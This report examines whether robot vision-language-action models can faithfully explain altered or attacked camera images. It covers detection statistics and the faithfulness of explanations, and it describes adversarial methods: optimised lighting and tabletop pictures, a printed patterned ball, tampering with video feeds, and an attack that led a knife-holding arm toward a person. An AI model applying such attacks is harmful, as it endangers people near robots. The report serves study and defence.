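# Natural-language explanations of altered or attacked images in robot vision, and their reliability

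## How a robot acts on camera images and how those images can be altered

Many robots use camera images to choose their movements, so a change in the image can change what the robot does. Some changes are accidental, such as glare from a window, fog or a failing sensor, and others are made by someone who wants the robot to fail. A few research systems now try to detect such changes and explain to the user in plain language what changed in the image, what caused it and how it affects the robot's behaviour. One is Evidence-3, a robot model trained to explain altered images. How much to trust these explanations depends partly on how a robot turns an image into a movement and what can happen to the image along the way.

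### From image to movement

Most of the robots covered in this report run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The term dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google built RT-2 from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Most current robot models still use RT-2's basic design, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

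*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a software-testing study of seven robot models, describes how such models usually work. Suppose the instruction is to put an apple on a plate. A tokenizer turns the sentence into numerical codes called tokens, and a vision encoder does the same for the camera image. Both sets of tokens go into a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which predicts further tokens that represent an action. A final layer converts those into movement values. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the apple is on the plate or the robot reaches its step limit. In OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that appears in many studies, the vision encoder has 600 million parameters and the language backbone, Llama 2, has 7 billion.

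For a single arm, each step of output comes to seven numbers:

A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The first three numbers in the model's output move the hand along each axis, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eva-VLA* that RT-2 and OpenVLA pick each number from 256 preset values, so a language model can produce a movement much as it produces a word. The newer π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous motion instead. Neither kind of output includes reasons, so a robot must also output text to explain its actions.

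In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes the model that Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA. UA.News reports in *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* that it combines one model that reads the instruction and the video and plans with another that generates the movement commands. Only Google's partners have it so far. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) introduces a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement. π0.5 is also still in use, and Intel's *Release Notes* for version 2026.0 of its robotics toolkit list it as a new addition.

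Outside researchers can only test models they can run. Wang and colleagues had to leave out RT-2 because Google never released it. The experiments below therefore use open models, mostly from 2022 to 2025, of which π0.5 is the closest to the current generation.

### Three kinds of alteration

Write x for the image the robot would have received and x′ for the one it did receive. Then

x′ = T(x)

where T stands for whatever made the difference: a lamp in the room, a scratch on the lens, or a line of code that rewrites pixels. Any such change is an alteration. Three kinds matter here, and discussions of "robustness" tend to run them together.

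A corruption is an image alteration that nobody designed to mislead, such as fog, blur or sensor noise. It arises while the robot is operating, and usually no one records exactly how it changed the image.

Experimenters simulate image corruption with randomly drawn photometric changes, which affect colour, brightness or noise but leave the objects where they were. Software draws a brightness factor or a blur level from some range and applies it to the reference image x. The experimenter then knows the change T exactly and can compare the result with x, whereas a robot at work has only the altered image x′.

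An adversarial perturbation is an alteration chosen, usually by optimisation, to make a model err. The attacker searches the versions of T within some limit for one that does the most harm to the model's output. One common limit is a small maximum change per pixel, such as 8/255. Digital images commonly store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this limit allows a red value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may shift each one separately. Brightening the whole picture by 30% would move the same red value by 36, more than four times the limit, and would be easy to notice. The other common form is a visible patch, such as a sticker or a printed picture, where the attacker may change the pixels by any amount but only in one region.

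Early work on the iCub, a humanoid research robot, showed that optimised changes to an image can affect a vision system far more than random changes of the same size. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied the system the robot used to recognise household objects. A pre-trained network reduced each image to 4,096 numbers, and a simpler classifier matched those numbers to an object the robot had learned. Random changes to the images moved the network's numbers by an average distance of 0.022, while optimised changes moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. This explains why a robot can tolerate a fair amount of random noise and still fail on a change that people barely notice. In one example, the system mistook a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup after an alteration that a person could barely see. In another, the researchers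 confined the changes to the bottle's label, as a sticker would. They did not make a physical sticker, and they tested only whether the system could name objects, not how the robot would move.

### What alterations do to current robots

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles objects on a table. They varied seven factors, one at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of tasks under normal conditions, 85.8% under changed light and 76.7% with noise in the image. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 59.1% under changed light and to 25.3% with noise. The original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under changed light.

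Much of that spread seems to come from where the cameras are. Some of the models have a camera on the robot's wrist as well as one watching the scene, and the close-up view changes less when the room lighting does. Under changed light, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a version without one. The effect of an altered image can also depend on which camera it comes from. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with black, success fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the scene camera, the models they tested still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

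OpenVLA can often cope with large changes in lighting. Wang and colleagues collected 1,434 simulated runs in which a model had succeeded under normal light, then repeated each one three times with the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. Overall, 61.3% of the runs still succeeded, and OpenVLA did best of the seven models at 77.9%. Liu and colleagues started from the same 76.5% success rate on LIBERO as Fei's group and saw OpenVLA fall only to 62% under randomly placed lights.

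The most likely explanation is that the three groups drew their changes from different ranges. Fei's group varied the direction, colour and shadows of the light as well as its strength, while Wang's group varied only its strength. Wang's figure also covers only scenes that the model had already passed. OpenVLA had passed just 217 out of 4,000, and those may well have been the easy ones. A claim that a robot is "robust to lighting" therefore means very little unless it specifies which lighting changes were tested.

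Eva-VLA compares random and optimised changes of the same type. Liu and colleagues described a light source by four numbers, two for position and one each for spread and intensity. They first set these numbers at random, then searched for the settings that made the robot fail most. They did the same with the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode or a QR code, on the tabletop. The search used only the models' outputs. The table gives average percentage failure rates in simulation.

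| Model | No change | Light, random | Light, optimised | Picture, random | Picture, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 38 | 63 | 33 | 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 26 | 48 | 21 | 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 12.5 | 34.5 | 14.3 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 46 |

Lighting changes cause π0.5 few problems within the range tested, which excluded extreme over- and underexposure. A harmless-looking picture left at a random spot on the table raises its failure rate to 12%, and one at the worst spot raises it to 46%. Such bad spots are rare enough that random placement seldom hits them. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 75% of the time with the optimised placement. When the researchers spread the placements ten times more widely, it failed 17% of the time, the same as with random placement.

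Eva-VLA also rotated the objects, which caused more failures than any other change. In the worst orientations, π0.5 failed 86% of the time. The camera image is still accurate in these cases because only the scene has changed, so an explanation that blamed the image would misidentify the cause.

An optimised object can do similar harm on real hardware. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a ball of 3 cm radius with an optimised surface pattern and put it in view of a two-armed robot. Over five tasks, the success rate of one model, RDT, fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. They report no trials with a plain ball, so some of the drop may come from having any strange object on the table. That probably doesn't account for most of it, because in uncluttered simulated scenes the weakest partial versions of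 the pattern lowered the two models' success rates by about 8 and 12 percentage points, compared with 32 and 40 for the full pattern. The paper also reports success rates near 2% in cluttered simulated scenes, but the models succeeded only about a third of the time there without the attack.

The ball did more harm when only the wrist cameras could see it than when only the overhead camera could. Wrist cameras help a robot cope with bad lighting, but they are apparently also effective targets for an attack.

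### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs access to the room to use Yang's ball, but changing pixels directly requires access to the image after the camera has formed it. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways an attacker might get that access: a supplier could hide malicious circuitry in the camera, someone could tamper with the robot's memory, or someone could alter the images on their way to a remote server. Remote servers are used because many robots lack the computing power to run a large model on board. They are still in use today, as UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. Huang and colleagues seem to underestimate how hard it would be to alter images sent over a properly encrypted link.

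An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. With full access to a model's internals (a white-box attack), Huang's group made it break a safety rule in about half of their tests. The rate was one in ten when they prepared the attack on a substitute model and then used it on the target, which is one form of black-box attack. Hiding a model's internals is still weak protection, because the searches behind Eva-VLA and the patterned ball worked without that access and only required running the target model many times.

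Huang's group counted safety violations, such as a blade coming too close to a person, whereas most studies count failed tasks. A failed task, such as a dropped apple, may not endanger anyone. In their physical test, a robot arm holding a knife was instructed to cut an apple, and in 4 of 10 trials it turned and approached a nearby person. They did not attack the robot live, but altered recorded images and replayed the resulting movements on it. Their models had 10 to 100 million parameters, while OpenVLA has more than 7 billion, and it is not known how often a large VLA would do the same.

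### Why words as well as an alarm

Melis and colleagues suggested a simple defence for the iCub. If an image was too far from anything in the training data, the robot would refuse to name the object and ask its human teacher, who would learn only that something was wrong. The defence helped, but stricter settings also rejected more ordinary images, and an attacker who could alter the image enough could still make one object indistinguishable from another.

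An alarm alone often gives the user too little to act on, because the right response depends on the cause. A blind can block glare, and a cloth can clean a smeared lens. If a picture on the table is causing the robot to make errors, someone can remove it. If someone is altering the video on its way to the server, the robot should stop, since cleaning or tidying won't help. With only an alarm, the user has to work out the cause, perhaps from an image in which nothing looks wrong.

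Explanations could also make frequent warnings easier to tolerate. Ordinary changes in light only slightly reduce π0.5's performance, and a user who gets a warning whenever a cloud passes will soon turn the warnings off. If the warning correctly adds "this will not affect the task", the user can let the robot continue.

All of this depends on the message being correct. A user who reads "glare" will pull down the blind. If the real cause is a tampered video feed, the robot will keep acting on that feed, and the user will have less reason to suspect it.

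## What an explanation claims and what would make it faithful

Suppose a tomato-picking arm in a greenhouse displays the message "The image has a hue shift caused by coloured light, so I may misjudge which fruit is ripe." This example is made up, but Evidence-3 is meant to produce messages like it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) present the system in *Explainable Adversarial-Robust Vision-Language-Action Model for Robotic Manipulation*. They designed it with farm robots in mind and say it explains the "causes and effects" of altered images, but they print no example of its output.

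The message contains three claims: what differs in the image (the stated change), what produced the difference (the stated cause) and how it affects the robot's behaviour (the stated effect). Any of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own check. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) similarly splits medical explanations into single claims and checks each one.

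### The greenhouse message, claim by claim

The stated change is a hue shift. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Suppose a camera would normally record a pixel on an unripe tomato as 90 red, 120 green and 60 blue, a yellowish green with a hue of 90°. If the values are changed to 135, 120 and 60, the hue becomes 48°, between yellow and orange, and the tomato looks riper than it is. The claim is true if hues in the image have shifted this way from those in the image the robot would otherwise have received. It is false if the image has only darkened or the tomatoes have simply ripened.

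An explanation that blames coloured light for an image's tint is false if the light was white and the camera's colour settings were wrong. It can also be only partly true. Most cameras estimate the colour of the light and correct for it, a step called automatic white balance. According to *Auto White-Balance Correction for Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2021), this correction usually assumes a single light source, so a scene with daylight on one side and indoor light on the other comes out with a reddish or bluish tint. The lighting and the camera produce that tint together, and a user who reads only about the lighting won't think of adjusting the camera.

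The stated effect is that the hue shift may make the robot misjudge which fruit is ripe. An experiment by Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shows how such a claim can be incomplete even when the light does cause failures. They instructed a real arm to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. SmolVLA, a small open VLA, succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials under ordinary light and in 21.3% under a coloured spotlight chosen to disrupt it. Only 22.2% of the failures under the spotlight were grasps of the wrong ball. In trial counts, wrong-colour grasps rose from 2 to 14 and all other failures from 15 to 49. A warning about confused colours would have been true but would have missed most of the failures.

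The word "may" also makes the explanation hard to test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. No single pick can refute a claim that something "may" happen, so a tester would have to watch many picks to see whether colour mistakes become more common when the hue shifts.

A robot can still act correctly when it gets the cause wrong. For example, it could pick the right tomato while misjudging the lighting. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) notes a similar pattern in its review of experiments on people, who judge surface colours fairly well under changing light but are poor at estimating the light itself.

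### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity to the input is how closely the change described in the explanation matches the actual change in the image. It depends only on the images and the text, so one can measure it without knowing how the robot works.

The other two properties come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing software. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". For a robot, faithfulness to the computation is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the model's output.

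Each property can hold without the other two:

- **Fidelity alone.** A message reads "Red values are 2 levels too high, so I skipped this fruit." The red values are indeed 2 levels too high, but the arm skipped the fruit because a leaf was in the way. The worker sees a normal picture and doesn't believe the message.
- **Faithfulness alone.** The arm's network responds to a normal image as if it had a red tint, and for that reason the arm skips a ripe tomato. "I skipped this fruit because the image is too red" correctly reports what determined the action. However, the image is not too red, and the worker can see that.
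- **Plausibility alone.** Sensor noise makes the arm miss a tomato, and the screen shows the message about coloured light. In a greenhouse full of lamps this sounds right, but it is wrong about both the image and the reason for the miss.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a general reason to expect explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce similar text, but nothing in that training ties the text to how the model reached its decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, such as a judge who relies on a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

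They conclude that human judgement can't test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Reference answers written by people can't test it either, for the same reason, so token accuracy, the share of generated words or word pieces that match a reference text, doesn't measure faithfulness.

An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the system chose its answers. A greenhouse message that appeared mainly when the arm was about to fail would help the worker in the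 same way, whatever cause it gave.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to grade faithfulness rather than declare explanations faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation loses something by simplifying the model. That loss is hard to dispute when one sentence explains a network with billions of parameters. But researchers have not agreed on how to grade faithfulness. They still use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the conclusions drawn from these tests can vary between tasks and models.

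### Why the image often cannot reveal the cause

A camera pixel combines the colour of a surface with the colour of the light on it. Cogo, Buzzelli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multispectral Sensors for Color Correction in Mobile Cameras*, give the standard formula for the value a sensor records in one colour channel, c:

I_c = ∫ R(λ) E(λ) S_c(λ) dλ

R(λ) is the share of light of wavelength λ that the surface reflects, E(λ) is the amount of that light falling on it, and S_c(λ) is the channel's sensitivity to it. The integral adds up the product over all visible wavelengths, and the camera keeps only the total. The argument then runs as follows:

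1. An ordinary camera keeps three totals per pixel, for red, green and blue. Many combinations of surface and light give the same three totals. *Fast Fourier Color Constancy* (2016) offers the example of a blue wall under white light and a white wall under blue light.
2. White balance then multiplies each channel by a number called a gain. If the red gain is 1.5 times too high, a red value of 90 becomes 135, just as it would if 50% more red light fell on the tomato.
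3. Someone who controls the video feed can write any value into any pixel, including 135.
4. A coloured lamp, a white-balance fault and an edited feed can therefore all produce the same image x′. A program that receives only x′ has to give the same answer in all three cases, or the same odds if it chooses at random. If that answer is "coloured light", it is wrong in two of them.

The match between a lamp and a white-balance fault is the weakest step because it is exact only in simple scenes. A nearby lamp lights some plants more than others and casts shadows, whereas white balance usually changes the whole frame in the same way. Crude edits can also be detectable. For example, rotating every pixel's hue leaves greys unchanged, since grey has no hue, but a red lamp would turn a grey plant pot pink. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found that the usual software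 colour changes look little like real white-balance errors, partly because cameras process the image further after setting the white balance.

A careful edit can look like a real white-balance error. Afifi and Brown used 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions in different colour settings, to work out how to give any photograph a realistic error of this kind. Their edited images cut the accuracy of six image classifiers by 10 to 11 percentage points. They wanted to make models more robust, but an attacker could use the same method. Details in the image can therefore never rule out an edited feed, although they can sometimes rule out a lamp.

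A program can still make an educated guess. *Illuminant Chromaticity Estimation from Interreflections* (2019) describes estimating the colour of the light from a single image as a problem with "infinitely many solutions", which programs narrow down with assumptions, such as that the colours in a scene average out to grey. These guesses are often good, but they can fail without any sign of error. In one ambiguous photograph from *A Multi-Hypothesis Approach to Color Constancy* (2020), the method chose a light colour that made a stone building white, which was plausible but wrong. In a greenhouse where lamps are common and attacks are rare, the explanation "coloured light" would usually be right, but it would be wrong during an attack, when the user most needs the correct answer.

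### What more than one image can show

A robot can use more than one picture. The table shows what four simple checks would find in the greenhouse, assuming an attacker edits only the video from one camera, after it leaves that camera.

| Check | Coloured lamp | White-balance fault | Edited feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White card in view | Tinted | Tinted | Tinted |
| Second camera beside the first | Tinted | Normal | Normal |
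| Camera's log of its red gain | Normal or low | High | Normal |
| Copy saved on the camera | Matches the received image | Matches | Differs |

The white card only shows that the tomatoes haven't simply ripened. The other checks distinguish between the three causes if the camera keeps a log and a copy. Afifi and Brown note that the data needed to undo a camera's processing is rarely available for pictures from the web, but a robot's owner can choose to store it.

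Researchers have tested more refined versions of these checks, mostly to correct colours rather than to detect tampering. Cogo and colleagues added a second sensor that measures 15 narrow bands of the spectrum instead of three broad ones, which reduced colour errors by up to 50% on simulated images. *Fast Fourier Color Constancy* used the exposure time and sensor type to lower the average error in estimating the light's colour by about 8%.

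A sequence of frames also helps. If the tomatoes turn orange between one frame and the next, the lighting has probably changed, because tomatoes don't ripen that fast. *A Benchmark for Temporal Color Constancy* (Qian, Käpylä and colleagues, 2020) provides 600 sequences recorded with a phone camera for testing methods that use several frames. Lamps on mains electricity also flicker, too fast for people to notice. *Dichromatic Model Based Temporal Color Constancy for AC Light Sources* (Yoo and Kim, 2019) uses a high-speed camera to work out a lamp's colour from its flicker, and *Light Source Separation and Intrinsic Image Decomposition Under AC Illumination* (Yoshida, 2023) uses flicker to separate several light sources.

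The cause often can't be determined from one image, but other sources may reveal it. If an attacker with wider access alters the log or fakes the flicker, the stated cause is only as reliable as the best-protected of these sources.

### Hard cases for the definitions

An imperceptible perturbation may have no everyday name. The nearest word, "noise", is misleading because it implies random changes, which affected the iCub's vision system far less than optimised ones. A user who reads "slight noise" will reasonably ignore it. A list of every changed pixel value would have perfect fidelity but be useless. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a similar worry about text that describes a model's internal activity, because a program might be able to reconstruct that activity perfectly from words that work as a private code no person could read. Fidelity is therefore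 worth measuring only at a level of detail that the user can act on. The best available message would probably be "The image contains small changes that do not look random, and I cannot describe them."

A correct description can also come from a separate detector. Kim and colleagues calculate three statistics from each image, write them into the robot's instruction and train the model to produce an explanation. If the detector finds a hue shift and the model repeats it, the message can have high fidelity. It may also be faithful to how the model produced the sentence, since the statistics may well have determined the words. Neither property shows that the message is faithful to how the model chose the movement, but a worker who reads "I may misjudge" will assume that it is.

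One common test of an explanation method is to replace a model's learned weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it explains nothing about the model. A detector that works only on the image would fail this test. Evidence-3 could pass it without being faithful. The same language model produces the words and feeds the part that predicts movements, so random weights would garble even a copied sentence. A better test would be to change the statistics in the instruction, keep the image the same, and see whether the words, the movement, or both change. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

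The hardest case is a true description of a change that had no effect on the action. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second version of SmolVLA on images with randomly changed hues, so that colour was no longer a reliable clue. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.8% of the time with normal images and 90.5% with greyscale ones, so it had apparently stopped using colour.

That made it bad at telling the real red and blue balls apart. It picked the wrong one in 37 of 80 trials under ordinary light and in 40 of 80 under the coloured spotlight (again converted from the published percentages). If this robot had displayed the greenhouse message under the spotlight, the message would have been right that the hue had shifted, that coloured light had caused the shift, and that the robot was likely to misjudge colours. Only the word "so" would have been wrong, because the robot was almost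 as likely to misjudge colours under ordinary light. The message would have had high fidelity and been very plausible, but the worker would have replaced the lamp when the fault lay in the robot's training.

### The test each claim needs

To check the stated change, one must measure how far the hue differs from that in the reference image x. On a working robot, an earlier frame can stand in for x, but only if the tomatoes, leaves and arm haven't moved much since.

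Checking the stated cause requires a record of how the image was altered, which a simulator can keep. Fei and colleagues changed the light inside the simulated scene but added noise to the finished image, so they knew which alterations came from the scene and which were added afterwards. In the images that Kim and colleagues used for training, software applied every hue shift. If their model's explanation attributes one of those shifts to coloured light, it is wrong about the cause, even if it matches the reference text word for word.

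Testing the stated effect requires changing the image while keeping the arm, the scene and the instruction the same. The tester gives the model the unaltered image x instead of the altered image x′ and compares the movements it produces. If the movements are the same, the alteration made no difference at that step. If they differ and the altered image had both a hue shift and noise, the tester has to undo only the hue shift to find out whether it was responsible.

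Asking a model how a change would affect its answer is no substitute for making the change and checking. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs part of the information for a question, such as a film's plot without its poster, asked what they would answer with the missing part, and then supplied it. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in the other two they never changed. For film genres, the typical model changed 70.1% of its answers, while the typical predicted rate was below 10% on every task. The wording of the prompt explains some of this gap but not most of it. The inputs were missing rather than altered, and the models controlled no robots. Still, a VLM that wrongly expects its answer to stay the same could just as easily state that a tint "will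 not affect the task".

Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-run intervention shows only whether a model's statements agree with its behaviour, which some researchers call self-consistency, and not whether they describe the computation inside the model. Agreement with behaviour is probably enough for a worker deciding whether to let the arm continue, but an engineer trying to repair the model would need to know more.

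## Detecting that an image has been altered

Before a robot can tell its user that coloured light has shifted the hues in its camera image, a program has to detect that the image is unusual. Detection outputs a yes, a no or a score. Identification names the kind of change, such as a tint, blur or noise, and an explanation also gives a cause and an effect. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) observes that almost all detectors only separate attacked images from unattacked ones, and it tries to add a category for accidental noise.

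Kim and colleagues give their robot model three statistics as part of its instruction: a Mahalanobis distance for unusual colours, a high-frequency energy ratio for noise, and the standard deviation of local entropy for irregular regions. Their poster gives no formulas or thresholds, so the versions below are the standard ones. The greenhouse numbers are made up.

### Distance from the usual colours

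HSV colour space describes a colour by its hue, its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (how bright it is). A program can average each of these over a whole image to get a list of three numbers, v. From a set of unaltered images it also calculates the usual average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

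D = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

If the three numbers vary independently, D is the square root of the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose a greenhouse camera's images have an average hue of 100° (standard deviation 10°), a saturation of 0.50 (0.05) and a value of 0.60 (0.10). Under a coloured lamp, one image measures 70°, 0.55 and 0.60. The deviations are 3, 1 and 0 standard deviations, so D = √(9 + 1 + 0), or about 3.2. A threshold of 2.8 would flag this image, but it would also flag 5% of ordinary images if they follow a bell curve.

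The covariance matters when the measurements are correlated. Suppose this camera's images usually get paler as they get brighter, with a correlation of −0.8 between saturation and value. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations brighter and 1.5 paler than average has a distance of only 1.6, because that combination is common on sunny days. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations brighter and 1.5 more vivid has a distance of 4.7, although neither deviation is unusual by itself.

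Tints, white-balance faults and large changes in brightness all raise the distance. A sunset or a red crate in front of the camera also raises it. A ripening crop does too, so reference images from June may be useless by August. Hue is an angle, so the ordinary average of 350° and 10°, which are both red, is 180°, which is cyan. A program that monitors ripe tomatoes has to average directions on the colour wheel instead.

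The distance misses alterations that barely change the averages. Noise that brightens some pixels and darkens others largely cancels out. A perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can move the average value by at most 0.03, a third of a standard deviation in this example. A sticker covering 2% of the picture, with a hue 100° away from the rest, moves the average hue by 2°.

### The share of fine detail

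Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A smooth wall has mostly low frequencies, while sensor noise, which differs from one pixel to the next, has many high ones. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves of different frequencies, and F(u,v) is the strength of the wave with frequency u in one direction and v in the other. The share of energy at high frequencies is

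R = Σ_high |F(u,v)|² / Σ_all |F(u,v)|²

where "high" means beyond some chosen cut-off. Take a single row of four pixels with brightness 100, 100, 120 and 120. Leaving out the average brightness, the transform has an energy of 1,600 at the lower frequency and none at the highest, so R = 0. Now add noise that alternately raises and lowers the pixels by 5, which gives 105, 95, 125 and 115. The highest frequency gains an energy of 400, and R rises to 400/2,000, or 20%. Some versions count the average brightness as low-frequency energy. That would cut the same result to 0.2%, so a threshold means nothing without the exact formula.

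Noise and finely patterned stickers raise R. Dense foliage, netting and gravel have a high R even in unaltered images. Making the whole image 30% brighter multiplies all the energy by the same factor and leaves R unchanged, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum. A pure hue shift also has no effect if the program works on a greyscale copy. Blur lowers R, so a program that checks only for high values will miss it.

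Some attacks may lower R rather than raise it. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ratio, high-frequency energy divided by low-frequency energy, on images designed to make chat models misbehave. Zhong's group expected these images to have less fine detail than normal ones, whereas Kim's group uses its ratio to find added noise. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The energy ratio alone reached about 67% on images with hidden instructions and 65% on images meant to get round a model's safety rules.

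Combining the ratio with a measure of how evenly the energy is spread across frequencies raised both figures to about 87%. But the test with hidden instructions used only 25 normal images, so each false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by four percentage points.

### How unevenly the detail is spread

Entropy measures how varied a set of values is. For one patch of an image it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

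where pᵢ is the share of the patch's pixels with brightness level i. A patch with a single brightness level has an entropy of 0 bits, one with two equally common levels has 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The statistic Kim's group names is the standard deviation of H over all the patches.

Suppose an image has four patches, two of plain wall with 2 bits each and two of leaves with 4 bits each. The mean is 3 bits and the standard deviation is 1. A busy sticker on the wall raises one wall patch to 6 bits, and the standard deviation rises to 1.4. Noise over the whole frame might raise the wall patches to 4 bits but the leaves, which already contain many brightness levels, only to 4.5, and the standard deviation would drop to 0.25.

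Glare can raise this statistic by turning one corner pure white, which has no entropy. A worker in a plain coat walking in front of the plants can raise it too. The statistic doesn't detect a sticker about as busy as the leaves it covers, or a uniform increase in brightness that doesn't push any pixels to their maximum, because such an increase shifts the brightness levels without changing how many pixels share each one.

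Together, the three statistics give a rough indication of how an image was altered. A large colour distance with normal detail suggests a tint, while extra fine detail spread more evenly over the frame suggests noise. The statistics are least useful for detecting small optimised changes, which can leave all three close to normal.

### Detectors that use a model's own responses

A perturbation that barely changes the pixel statistics may still greatly change a model's response, as it did on the iCub. Several detectors check for that change in the response rather than examining the pixels.

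Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use models of the CLIP type, which convert both images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a sentence that match have embeddings that point in similar directions. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It compares the image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, which gives 70 similarity scores.
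2. It summarises the scores in each of the seven categories by four numbers: the total of the positive scores, the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum. That makes 28 features.
3. It adds 15 more. Some measure whether related prompts get similar scores, and two are squared Mahalanobis distances from the usual scores for unaltered images. Two others measure how much the response changes when the program slightly shifts, blurs or adjusts the contrast of the image.
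4. A small neural network turns the 43 features into one score. The vision-language model itself stays unchanged.

They tested it on three collections of small labelled photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), with three versions of the image encoder and five attacks. PGD changes the pixels in many small steps within a limit, and MI-FGSM does the same with momentum. CW searches for a small change that fools the model. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and Flow bends the image instead of recolouring it.

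The detector's AUC ranged from 91.0% to nearly 100% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and from 90.1% to 99.8% when it was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks. The detector transferred well to those attacks, although all five had the same goal of making the model name the wrong object. None of the images came from a robot.

A much simpler check, which uses only the model's confidence in its answer, did better than the response profile in 6 of the 15 combinations of attack and encoder on Tiny-ImageNet. But the simpler check's AUC fell as low as 58% on STL-10, so the response profile's main advantage is consistency.

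A user cannot tell from AUC how often the alarm will be wrong. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a detection rate for only one combination, PGD on CIFAR-10 with one encoder. Their detector caught 92.9% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 86.6% without the shifted and blurred copies. Those copies increase the time per image from 13 to about 29 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

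*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines where an image's embedding lies among those of unaltered images, without using the prompts. One of its four scores is again the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the embedding instead of the three colour averages. Another is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. With one version of CLIP, all four scores perfectly separated attacked CIFAR-10 images from normal ones. On the more varied ImageNet, catching 95% of attacks meant also flagging 9.3% of normal images with the Mahalanobis score and 1.6% with the nearest-neighbour score.

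These results depend heavily on what the attack targets. ALBEF, another of the models tested, merges image and text into a joint representation. When the attack targeted that representation, the nearest-neighbour score did little better than guessing on ImageNet, and catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 94% of normal images.

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) show a VLM an image, ask it an irrelevant question such as "Is there a clock?" and ignore the answer. At each of the model's 32 layers, they record its attention to each of 32 pieces of the image. A simple classifier then uses these 1,024 numbers to predict whether someone has attacked the image. They trained the classifier on 5,000 normal photographs and attacked copies of them. It caught 96.5% of new attacks of the same kind, with false alarms on about 1% of normal images.

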